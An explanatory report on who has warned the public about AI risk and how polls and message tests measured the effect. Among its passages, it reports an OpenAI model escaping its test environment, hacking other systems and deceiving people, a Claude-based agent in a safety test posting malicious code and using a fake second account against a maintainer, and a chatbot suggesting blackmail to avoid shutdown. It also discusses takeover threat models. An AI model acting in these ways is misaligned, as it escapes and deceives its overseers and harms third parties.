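The best-known people who have warned about AI include some who sell it. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tested their names in dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show which sentences they like, then discuss what they heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

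The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run companies that build the technology, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious did not test the three names separately, so it is unclear whether Musk, who had worked for a Republican president, was more persuasive to conservatives than to liberals.

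Before the second round, details emerged of an incident connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Predictions that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

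A speaker's warning depends on people trusting the speaker, but the incident required much less trust. People could understand that a model had got out without having an opinion of Altman. Carson had relied on the same effect when she followed her invented town with real farms. The incident also helps with a problem Trippenbach and colleagues had identified a year earlier, that ordinary people had nothing to compare a loss of control with.

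The comparison between the rounds is unreliable, however, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI is making people dumber, which participants had not believed about themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, after which people began to mention *Terminator* and *2001*. Different people may have taken part each time, the firm does not report the number of participants, and there was no control group. A randomized version would be easy to run, with the executives in half of the scripts and the incident in the other half. Until someone does that, the result is promising but does not measure the effect.

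Engagious also tested a script in favor of AI, and it did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of longer lives, more food and a richer economy. They doubted that AI would solve the energy shortage it was helping to cause, and they did not want it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. The script itself may have been weak, since Engagious was looking for the best case for safety rules and had little reason to strengthen a script it describes as the opposition's. A promoter with a working product would also have more to offer than forecasts.

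Whether people accepted the warning had a limited effect on their support for policy. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but would accept particular rules.

### From an audience to a country

Studies like these measure people who received the message. To estimate the effect on a whole country, multiply the change among those people by the share of the population they make up:

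national change = (people reached ÷ population) × change among people reached

Suppose a broadcast reaches 40 million people in a country of 165 million, close to the audience Ley claimed for "Man in Space" in the United States in 1955. If it raises support for some policy among its viewers by 6 points, as much as Soares moved his audience's estimates, average support across the country rises by about 1.5 points, because only about 24 percent of the population watched. In the United States today, with around 340 million people, the same broadcast would raise the average by about 0.7 points.

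An ordinary poll could not detect that. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people each on the same question. To detect a change of 1.5 points, each poll would need roughly 8,500 people. A speaker could therefore have a real effect on tens of millions of viewers without ordinary polls detecting it. A jump of 10 points after a single speech almost certainly has other causes as well.

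Jacobsen used the same reasoning to explain why he studied carbon offsets rather than electricity bills. If 2 percent of the people in a zip code saw Gore's film and each cut their electricity use by 10 percent, the total would fall by only 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from the effect of a mild week.

The formula assumes that viewers keep their new opinion and don't influence anyone else. If half of the effect fades within a month, the 1.5 points fall to about 0.7. If each viewer instead tells one person who missed the broadcast, and that person moves half as far, the total rises to about 2.2. Repeated broadcasts could add more, but much of the audience would be the same people, who would have less to learn each time.

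The calculation also counts every viewer equally, which is reasonable for estimating the effect on a poll but not on legislation. By the same arithmetic, the 15 million people who watched the CBS program on Carson in 1963 would have moved national opinion by about half a point, but Senator Ribicoff announced his hearings the day after the broadcast.

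## Who has warned the public about AI, and what did the warnings change?

Scientists were warning about intelligent machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, but for decades the public took little notice. Since 2023, the people warning about AI have included two winners of computing's highest award, a pope, and employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but it is much harder to show that any of these people caused that worry.

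### From Wiener to Musk

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to the head of the American car workers' union in 1949 to warn that automatic factories would put its members out of work. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that a fast machine may carry out its instructions before anyone can interfere, so people should be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

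Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote a program in the 1960s called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not make some decisions, such as a judge's, however well they perform.

In 2014 two much more famous people took up the subject. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk compared building it to "summoning the demon". Musk then gave $10 million for safety research, and in 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI more safely than a company like Google would. No early warning had a clearer effect than Musk's, which led to the creation of another developer that became a leader in the race he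 had been worried about.

### What the current warners claim

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks, the software behind modern AI, which learns from examples instead of following written rules. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks and received the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) quotes him comparing human control of a smarter machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent risk of human extinction seemed a reasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

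Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He has worked more through governments, testifying to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and chairing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 countries.

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too. The statement gave no probability, mechanism or policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. The statement therefore clearly influenced what a politician said. The evidence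 that it influenced law is weaker, because the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, has been writing about the danger of AI since the early 2000s. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a machine much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, so every country should stop trying to build one. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Soares said he takes companies seriously when they say they want to build AI that exceeds people at every mental task. The interviewer, Jon Bateman, thought more people see such statements as publicity. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, though the list doesn't include sales figures.

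Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed safety at a US government AI center, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. On November 9, 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures, three public evenings in a Toronto theater and online, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and an ordinary person, or even a president, could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the US military.

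Christiano's explanation is that a model trained for good ratings learns to get good ratings, which is not the same as learning to help. His example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public site. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second account, posed as an ordinary user and argued on its own behalf. Days later, Christiano told a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, and he admitted that few people shared this view.

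Pope Leo XIV's concern is broader. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. Leo has a far larger organization to repeat his message than any scientist does, but in 2015 most American priests seem not to have passed on Pope Francis's letter about the climate.

### Harms that have already happened

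Other critics think the talk of extinction is itself a problem. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string likely words together without understanding them. The paper warned about biased training data and the cost of running ever larger models. Google pushed Gebru out over it in December 2020, though the company said she had resigned. She and Bender argue that stories about all-powerful machines distract from the people AI is already hurting and flatter the companies selling it.

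Gebru's warning had a clearer result than Hinton's. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested face-analysis products from three companies and found that they misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women as much as 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. A second test the following year found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors. Two other companies, which the first study had not named, still did badly. They serve as a rough control group, so the improvement probably came from the publicity and not just from general progress in the technology. Gebru and Buolamwini could count the errors in a product that anyone could buy, and its maker could fix them within months, but nobody can test the risk of an AI takeover that way.

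### Polls on extinction

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023, about a month before Hinton's departure from Google became public, and the firm surveyed another 1,989 that November. It asked again in 2024 and reported a lower figure late that year. YouGov (2025) found that concern had begun to rise.

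| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | An open letter in late March called for a six-month pause |
| YouGov, November 20, 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | Hinton had left Google; researchers and executives had signed the extinction statement |
| YouGov, 2024 | 15% | 24% | 39% | |
| YouGov, late 2024 | | | 36% | Hinton received the Nobel Prize |
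| YouGov, March 2025 | | | 37% | |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | Yudkowsky and Soares's book was still three months away |

Public concern was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, before Hinton's departure and the 2023 statement, and it kept falling for another year. The surveys could have missed a brief rise in May or June, and the April figure may have been unusually high because the letter calling for a pause was still in the news. But the table shows no lasting rise in concern after either event.

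One possible reason for the decline is that people were trying AI and nothing terrible was happening to them. Between March and late 2024, the share of Americans who used AI tools rose from 51 to 59 percent. But people who said they knew more about AI were not less worried. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 49 percent were concerned about extinction.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot have caused the six-point rise in early 2025, because the book had not come out yet. The margin of error was about 4 points, so some of that rise could be chance.

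A broader question did show a large change in 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The warnings came that year, but it was also ChatGPT's first full year, and a yearly survey can't separate their effects. The share has barely changed since. It was 50 percent in 2025, before the book, and 52 percent in late June 2026, a month after the pope's encyclical. Neither the book nor the encyclical seems to have changed how Americans feel about AI in general, although Pew did not ask about extinction or human dignity.

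Polls with different wording produce very different levels of alarm:

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Is it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity? (Yahoo/YouGov) | 53% yes |
| May–June 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (The Argument) | 27% yes |
| September 2026 | Is there at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (Politico) | About two thirds yes |
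| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac) | 73% very or somewhat |

The first result comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the second from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the third from Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), and the fourth from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the gap between the second and fourth results probably comes from differences in the questions, so the two don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled in four months. A person can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* criticized YouGov's "how concerned" wording as likely to bias the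 answers.

Many people who think extinction from AI is likely don't treat it as urgent either. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The Seismic Foundation's message test also suggests this, since extinction ranked last of its six themes.

### The resignation that 150 million views followed

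The warning with the largest recorded audience came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, but one person can account for several views, and nobody knows how many readers were American.

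Coxon had left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, so he could say he had nothing to gain by exaggerating how powerful its models were. Other insiders then backed him by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations of safety researchers in arguing for the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced models. Amodei published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop".

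Coxon helped prompt some of these statements, and Trahan came close to saying so, but she also mentioned AI models that had broken out of their laboratories. In July, about 1,400 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to prepare ways to slow development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* had reported the change in Washington that May and linked it to the release of two powerful new models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. On that account, the technology had alarmed Congress before Coxon provided language that people could quote.

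His effect on the public is uncertain. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came out soon after his post, but a high number in a single poll doesn't show an increase. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In late September 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life, but a post that transformed opinion about AI would probably have affected both.

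Answers about policy also vary from poll to poll. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI is advanced enough to justify an outright pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four choices, 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down.

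### The Center for AI Safety hires a spokesman

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety set out to create a public voice by hiring John Sherman, an award-winning journalist who had started a podcast about AI risk after reading about it and becoming frightened. The center's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, named him national spokesperson and promised podcasts, video advertisements and partnerships with influencers to make the danger "a kitchen-table conversation". Sherman spoke more bluntly in it, saying that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

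Sherman did not stay in the job long. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum named dirk wrote that the center had fired him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the risk. This account is second-hand, and other users said they didn't know the full story. Some thought the center had given in to a hostile compilation of clips from his show. Others replied that a spokesman's audience includes unstable people.

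Sherman went on making podcasts and videos through a group called GuardRailNow. He asked for $300,000 on a fundraising page, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, which showed $250 raised, though he may have had other sources of money. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) gave its public engagement work to Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications for the trading app Robinhood. Her announcement included the words "clarity and urgency" and did not mention anyone's family.

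### How loudly to warn

The center's choice between Sherman and Nadhiri is part of a wider argument among people who accept that the danger is real. Some think the field is bad at talking to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, telling a room of video creators that phrases like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 million for a single video it paid an established creator to make.

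Some advocates would frighten people first and leave the qualifications for later. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million views. Sagan's failed forecast about Kuwait's oil fires is a reason to be careful with this method.

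Others worry about polarization. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness in AI, said that money pouring into rival camps had led policymakers to either embrace or resist safety, while harm to civil rights got less attention. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that the public has begun to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 61 and 44 percent by September 2026. The warnings may have persuaded mainly liberals, but liberals could also have been reacting to the Trump administration's closeness to the industry.

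The partisan split is still much smaller than the one over climate change. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little, both supported a recent declaration that called for keeping humans in charge.

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities found a manifesto by him warning of human extinction. An online account in his name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". OpenAI would benefit from quieter critics, and one attack is little evidence of how a book affects its other readers. But violence is a real risk of telling a very large audience that a few identifiable people may be about to kill everyone.

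### Does an unlikely danger deserve attention?

Jerry Kaplan thinks the warnings are wrong, however anyone phrases them. He earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the public debate "a real clown show". He said the idea that machines will "come alive", resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants people to focus on nearer problems, such as cybersecurity and who pays when a product causes harm. Gary Marcus, another AI researcher, also takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everybody.

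Kaplan is right that a resentful machine is a poor basis for policy, but Christiano's argument doesn't depend on one. His agent with the fake account had no grievance and was trying to finish a task. Marcus's objection is harder to answer, because a model that deceives a software maintainer is still far from being able to kill eight billion people.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a reply that does not depend on who is right. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already does harm. Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. In symbols, if a precaution costs *c* and a disaster would do damage *L*, the precaution is worth taking when the probability *p* satisfies

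*p* > *c* / *L*

If the potential damage is a thousand times greater, a precaution of the same cost is therefore worthwhile at a thousandth of the probability. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. Seven people died. Human extinction would kill more than a billion times as many, so on deaths alone, a precaution of the same cost would be worthwhile at less than a billionth of the probability.

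Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough guide to acceptable risk. If Kaplan were 99.9 percent sure that AI will not destroy humanity, the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance would still be 10,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since a single flight is much smaller in scale than a whole technology, but Kaplan would need to be extraordinarily certain to meet any similar standard.

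One weakness of the principle is that almost any catastrophe someone can imagine will clear a bar that low. Price answers that we should listen to experts, and he points out that some of the field's leading scientists are worried, while others are not. Precautions can also do harm. A long pause might delay medicines that would save many lives, which would make *c* large too. Price's argument is a good reason to study the danger and not to mock the people who raise it. It doesn't settle whether to stop building AI, and he did not claim that it did. He also thought it was a mistake to choose between present and future harms, because the same institutions will have to deal with both.

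### Hinton, Coxon and the five tests

Hinton looks like the strongest candidate. Journalists constantly call him the "godfather of AI", which is evidence of press attention but not of how many voters would recognize his name. He has the knowledge, and since leaving Google he has had no employer in the industry to please. But some of his peers are unconvinced. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years.

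People repeat Hinton's nickname and his 10 percent estimate more often than his reasons. He mostly offers comparisons, such as a child supervising an adult, which are easy to picture but don't describe something that has already gone wrong. He has had little effect on policy so far. In 2024 he and Bengio publicly supported a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Public concern about extinction from AI fell in the year and a half after Hinton left Google.

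Coxon had almost none of Hinton's advantages. He was unknown before September 2026 and may be forgotten soon. But giving up his shares gave people a reason to trust him, and politicians from both parties reacted to what he wrote. Far more people shared his account than have shared Hinton's lectures, perhaps because it was a story about colleagues who are afraid of their own work. He had no machine to show, but his resignation was news in itself, and the recent escapes of AI models made his account easier to believe. The reactions in Washington are the best evidence so far that one person's warning about AI had an effect, though by December 2026 they had not produced a law that anyone could credit to him.

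## Who makes the case for AI, and does the public believe them?

The heads of the companies that Coxon accused of gambling with people's lives also make most of the public case for AI. Five have been especially prominent: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026. All five promise that AI will make people more capable or better off. Some also warn that it could destroy jobs or escape human control. Few Americans say they trust AI executives a lot.

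### What the five have promised

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity," Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." Lewis Strauss had made the same promise about electricity. Altman also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich fast enough to consider policies that had never been possible.

Amodei has made the most detailed promises about AI and also given the starkest warnings. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," he argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. Seven months later, he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

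Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, and is now its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, felt "close at hand." He added that it would bring "an incredible new age of discovery and wonder" if people got the next steps right, a condition that carries a warning a casual reader could miss.

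In a blog post at the end of December 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an updated version of Steve Jobs's "bicycle for the mind," so that people would think of AI as a support for human potential and not a substitute for it.

Huang told an audience at the Milken Institute's conference in May 2025 that they would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. He meant this partly to encourage people to learn the tools, though workers replaced in this way would still lose their jobs. Of the five, he was the least inclined to talk about catastrophe. Nvidia announced that he resigned as chief executive and left its board on November 12, 2026. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is filling in until the board finds a successor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, reports that he left after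 a two-week scandal.

### Nine hours in September

The industry's warnings were most coordinated on Saturday, September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" at 10 a.m., a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to slow the development of new models. He wrote that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

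In an interview released the same day as his statement, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei limited his proposal. He argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, since a longer delay would let projects that had not slowed down overtake them.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture," an attempt to get rules that favor the leading companies. Berkowitz suggested a less sinister but still self-interested motive. With elections 51 days away and members of Congress demanding action, offering restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

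### Is the warning against their interest?

People tend to believe a speaker more when the message seems to go against the speaker's interest. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologist Elaine Walster and two colleagues had students read an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stricter ones. By that reasoning, an executive who says his product might be catastrophic should be very convincing.

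It depends on what the listener thinks the salesman would have said anyway. In terms of odds:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance he would warn if the danger were real ÷ chance he would warn if it were not)

Suppose a listener thinks an executive would warn of a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should multiply the listener's odds that the danger is real by nine. If the listener suspects that warnings attract investors, and so raises the 10 percent to 60 percent, the warning should multiply the odds by only 1.5. People who agree about the technology may therefore disagree about Amodei's warnings because they judge his motives differently.

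Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online course company DeepLearning.AI, is in the suspicious group. In a letter to readers, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he wrote that much of the hype about danger comes from leading companies trying to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He thinks this has damaged public trust in the whole field, and that some companies also use fear to lobby for laws that would hamper competitors such as open-source developers. Huang made a similar complaint in June 2025, saying Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this.

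Ng and Huang had interests too. Ng's company teaches people to use AI, and Huang sold chips to almost everyone who builds it, so both stood to lose from a frightened public. The timing of the warnings also weakens the theory that they are advertising. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and had nothing to sell for years afterwards.

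Some warnings make better advertising than others. The claim that AI could do the work of half the junior staff is a sales pitch to an employer, even though it threatens the staff. Ng made a similar point when he wrote that many people take "higher productivity" to mean layoffs, or more money for the boss. A warning that agents may escape their developer's control is much harder to explain as marketing to customers, since few businesses want software that might break into someone else's computers. It could still impress an investor who cares mainly about how powerful the next model will be.

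The other obvious question is why someone who believes this keeps building AI. Anthropic has always answered that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for developers who worry about safety to be at the front. Amodei makes the same argument about China when he sets a limit on slowing down. The argument is coherent and may be right, but any competitor can make it about any other, as Musk did about Google when he helped found OpenAI. Listeners also can't check it, because nobody can observe what the race would look like without Anthropic. Coxon avoided the problem by quitting before his shares vested. Altman made a smaller sacrifice of the same kind when he put off a share sale, though delaying a sale doesn't mean giving up the money.

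### What the public seems to have heard

The clearest way to test whether an executive's warnings about AI change how much people trust him would be to show some people his promise alone and others the same promise with his warning, then ask both groups how much they trust him. None of the public polls on AI leaders does this. Engagious came closest when it quoted three executives' fears of catastrophe. The quotes persuaded liberals more than conservatives.

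One survey suggests that the public gives the executives little credit for candor. In *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling firm Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) asked 1,048 American adults on May 6, 2026, which of a long list of statements about AI companies they agreed with. Only 13 percent agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, while a third agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. By then Amodei had been warning about lost jobs for a year, and both he and Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

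People may not have heard the warnings, or they may have had other risks in mind. The most common complaints in the survey were about misinformation, lost jobs and misuse of personal data, and only 20 percent agreed that AI products posed a real risk of ending human civilization. An executive who talks about extinction can look evasive to someone worried about data collection. The survey also came four months before the September 12 statements, and its questions were about companies in general, some of which have said very little about danger.

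The warnings may have done harm even where people believed them. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that AI causes job losses much less often than people think, and that predictions of a "bloodbath" in hiring are "clearly influencing" young people's pessimism. This influence is plausible, but the article cites no test of it, and graduates who can't find work know from experience that hiring is slow, whether or not they have heard Amodei's warnings.

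### Who should be in charge?

In November 2026, AI executives began to argue publicly about a promise that many people heard as a threat. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this could be done safely. They reason from the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show a machine drives more safely than a person, people who insist on driving put others at risk. They apply the same reasoning to preventing disasters and curing diseases, where they think refusing to let the better decision-maker decide would also lead to deaths.

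Mills collected several similar remarks that Amodei had made earlier. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries had them first. "Machines of Loving Grace" described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But Mills also quoted him as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

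Anthropic's rivals had already taken the opposite position without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month.

Amodei replied on X within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that even if an autocrat could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing whether AI should govern society, which he opposes, with whether it should carry out a whole task such as driving a car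 or designing a cancer drug, which he often favors because it could save lives. He also named cases where companies might need to slow down or stop, including severe job losses and AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision.

Amodei then accused his competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its story.

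The distinction between governing and doing a task answers part of the Axios report. Driving a car is clearly a task, but deciding how to distribute an economy's resources is much closer to governing, even if the AI bases its choices on human values, as Amodei suggested. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. He did cite essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight, so the fairest reading is that he has made both kinds of statement over several years and Axios stressed one of them.

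Amodei's charge against his rivals also has some force. OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and they give up nothing by praising human agency. But Amodei had commercial reasons to object. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before, and the share price fell below its starting level on the day he replied.

The dispute shows that executives have little control over which half of a mixed message people repeat. Eric Drexler had the same problem with his self-copying machines. Amodei saw a machine that makes better medical decisions as part of AI's promise. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated because they feared talk of handing over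 decisions would add to the public backlash.

### Nine leaders, and a majority against each

The most quoted poll on trust in these people came out in August 2026. CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust* that a majority distrusted each of them. The poll did not ask about Hassabis.

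| Leader | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% | About 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | 26% | About 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | About 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

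The trust figures are from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, which ranks Huang between Zuckerberg and Pichai but doesn't give his figure. Most of the exact distrust figures are from Wilkins (2026), *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*.

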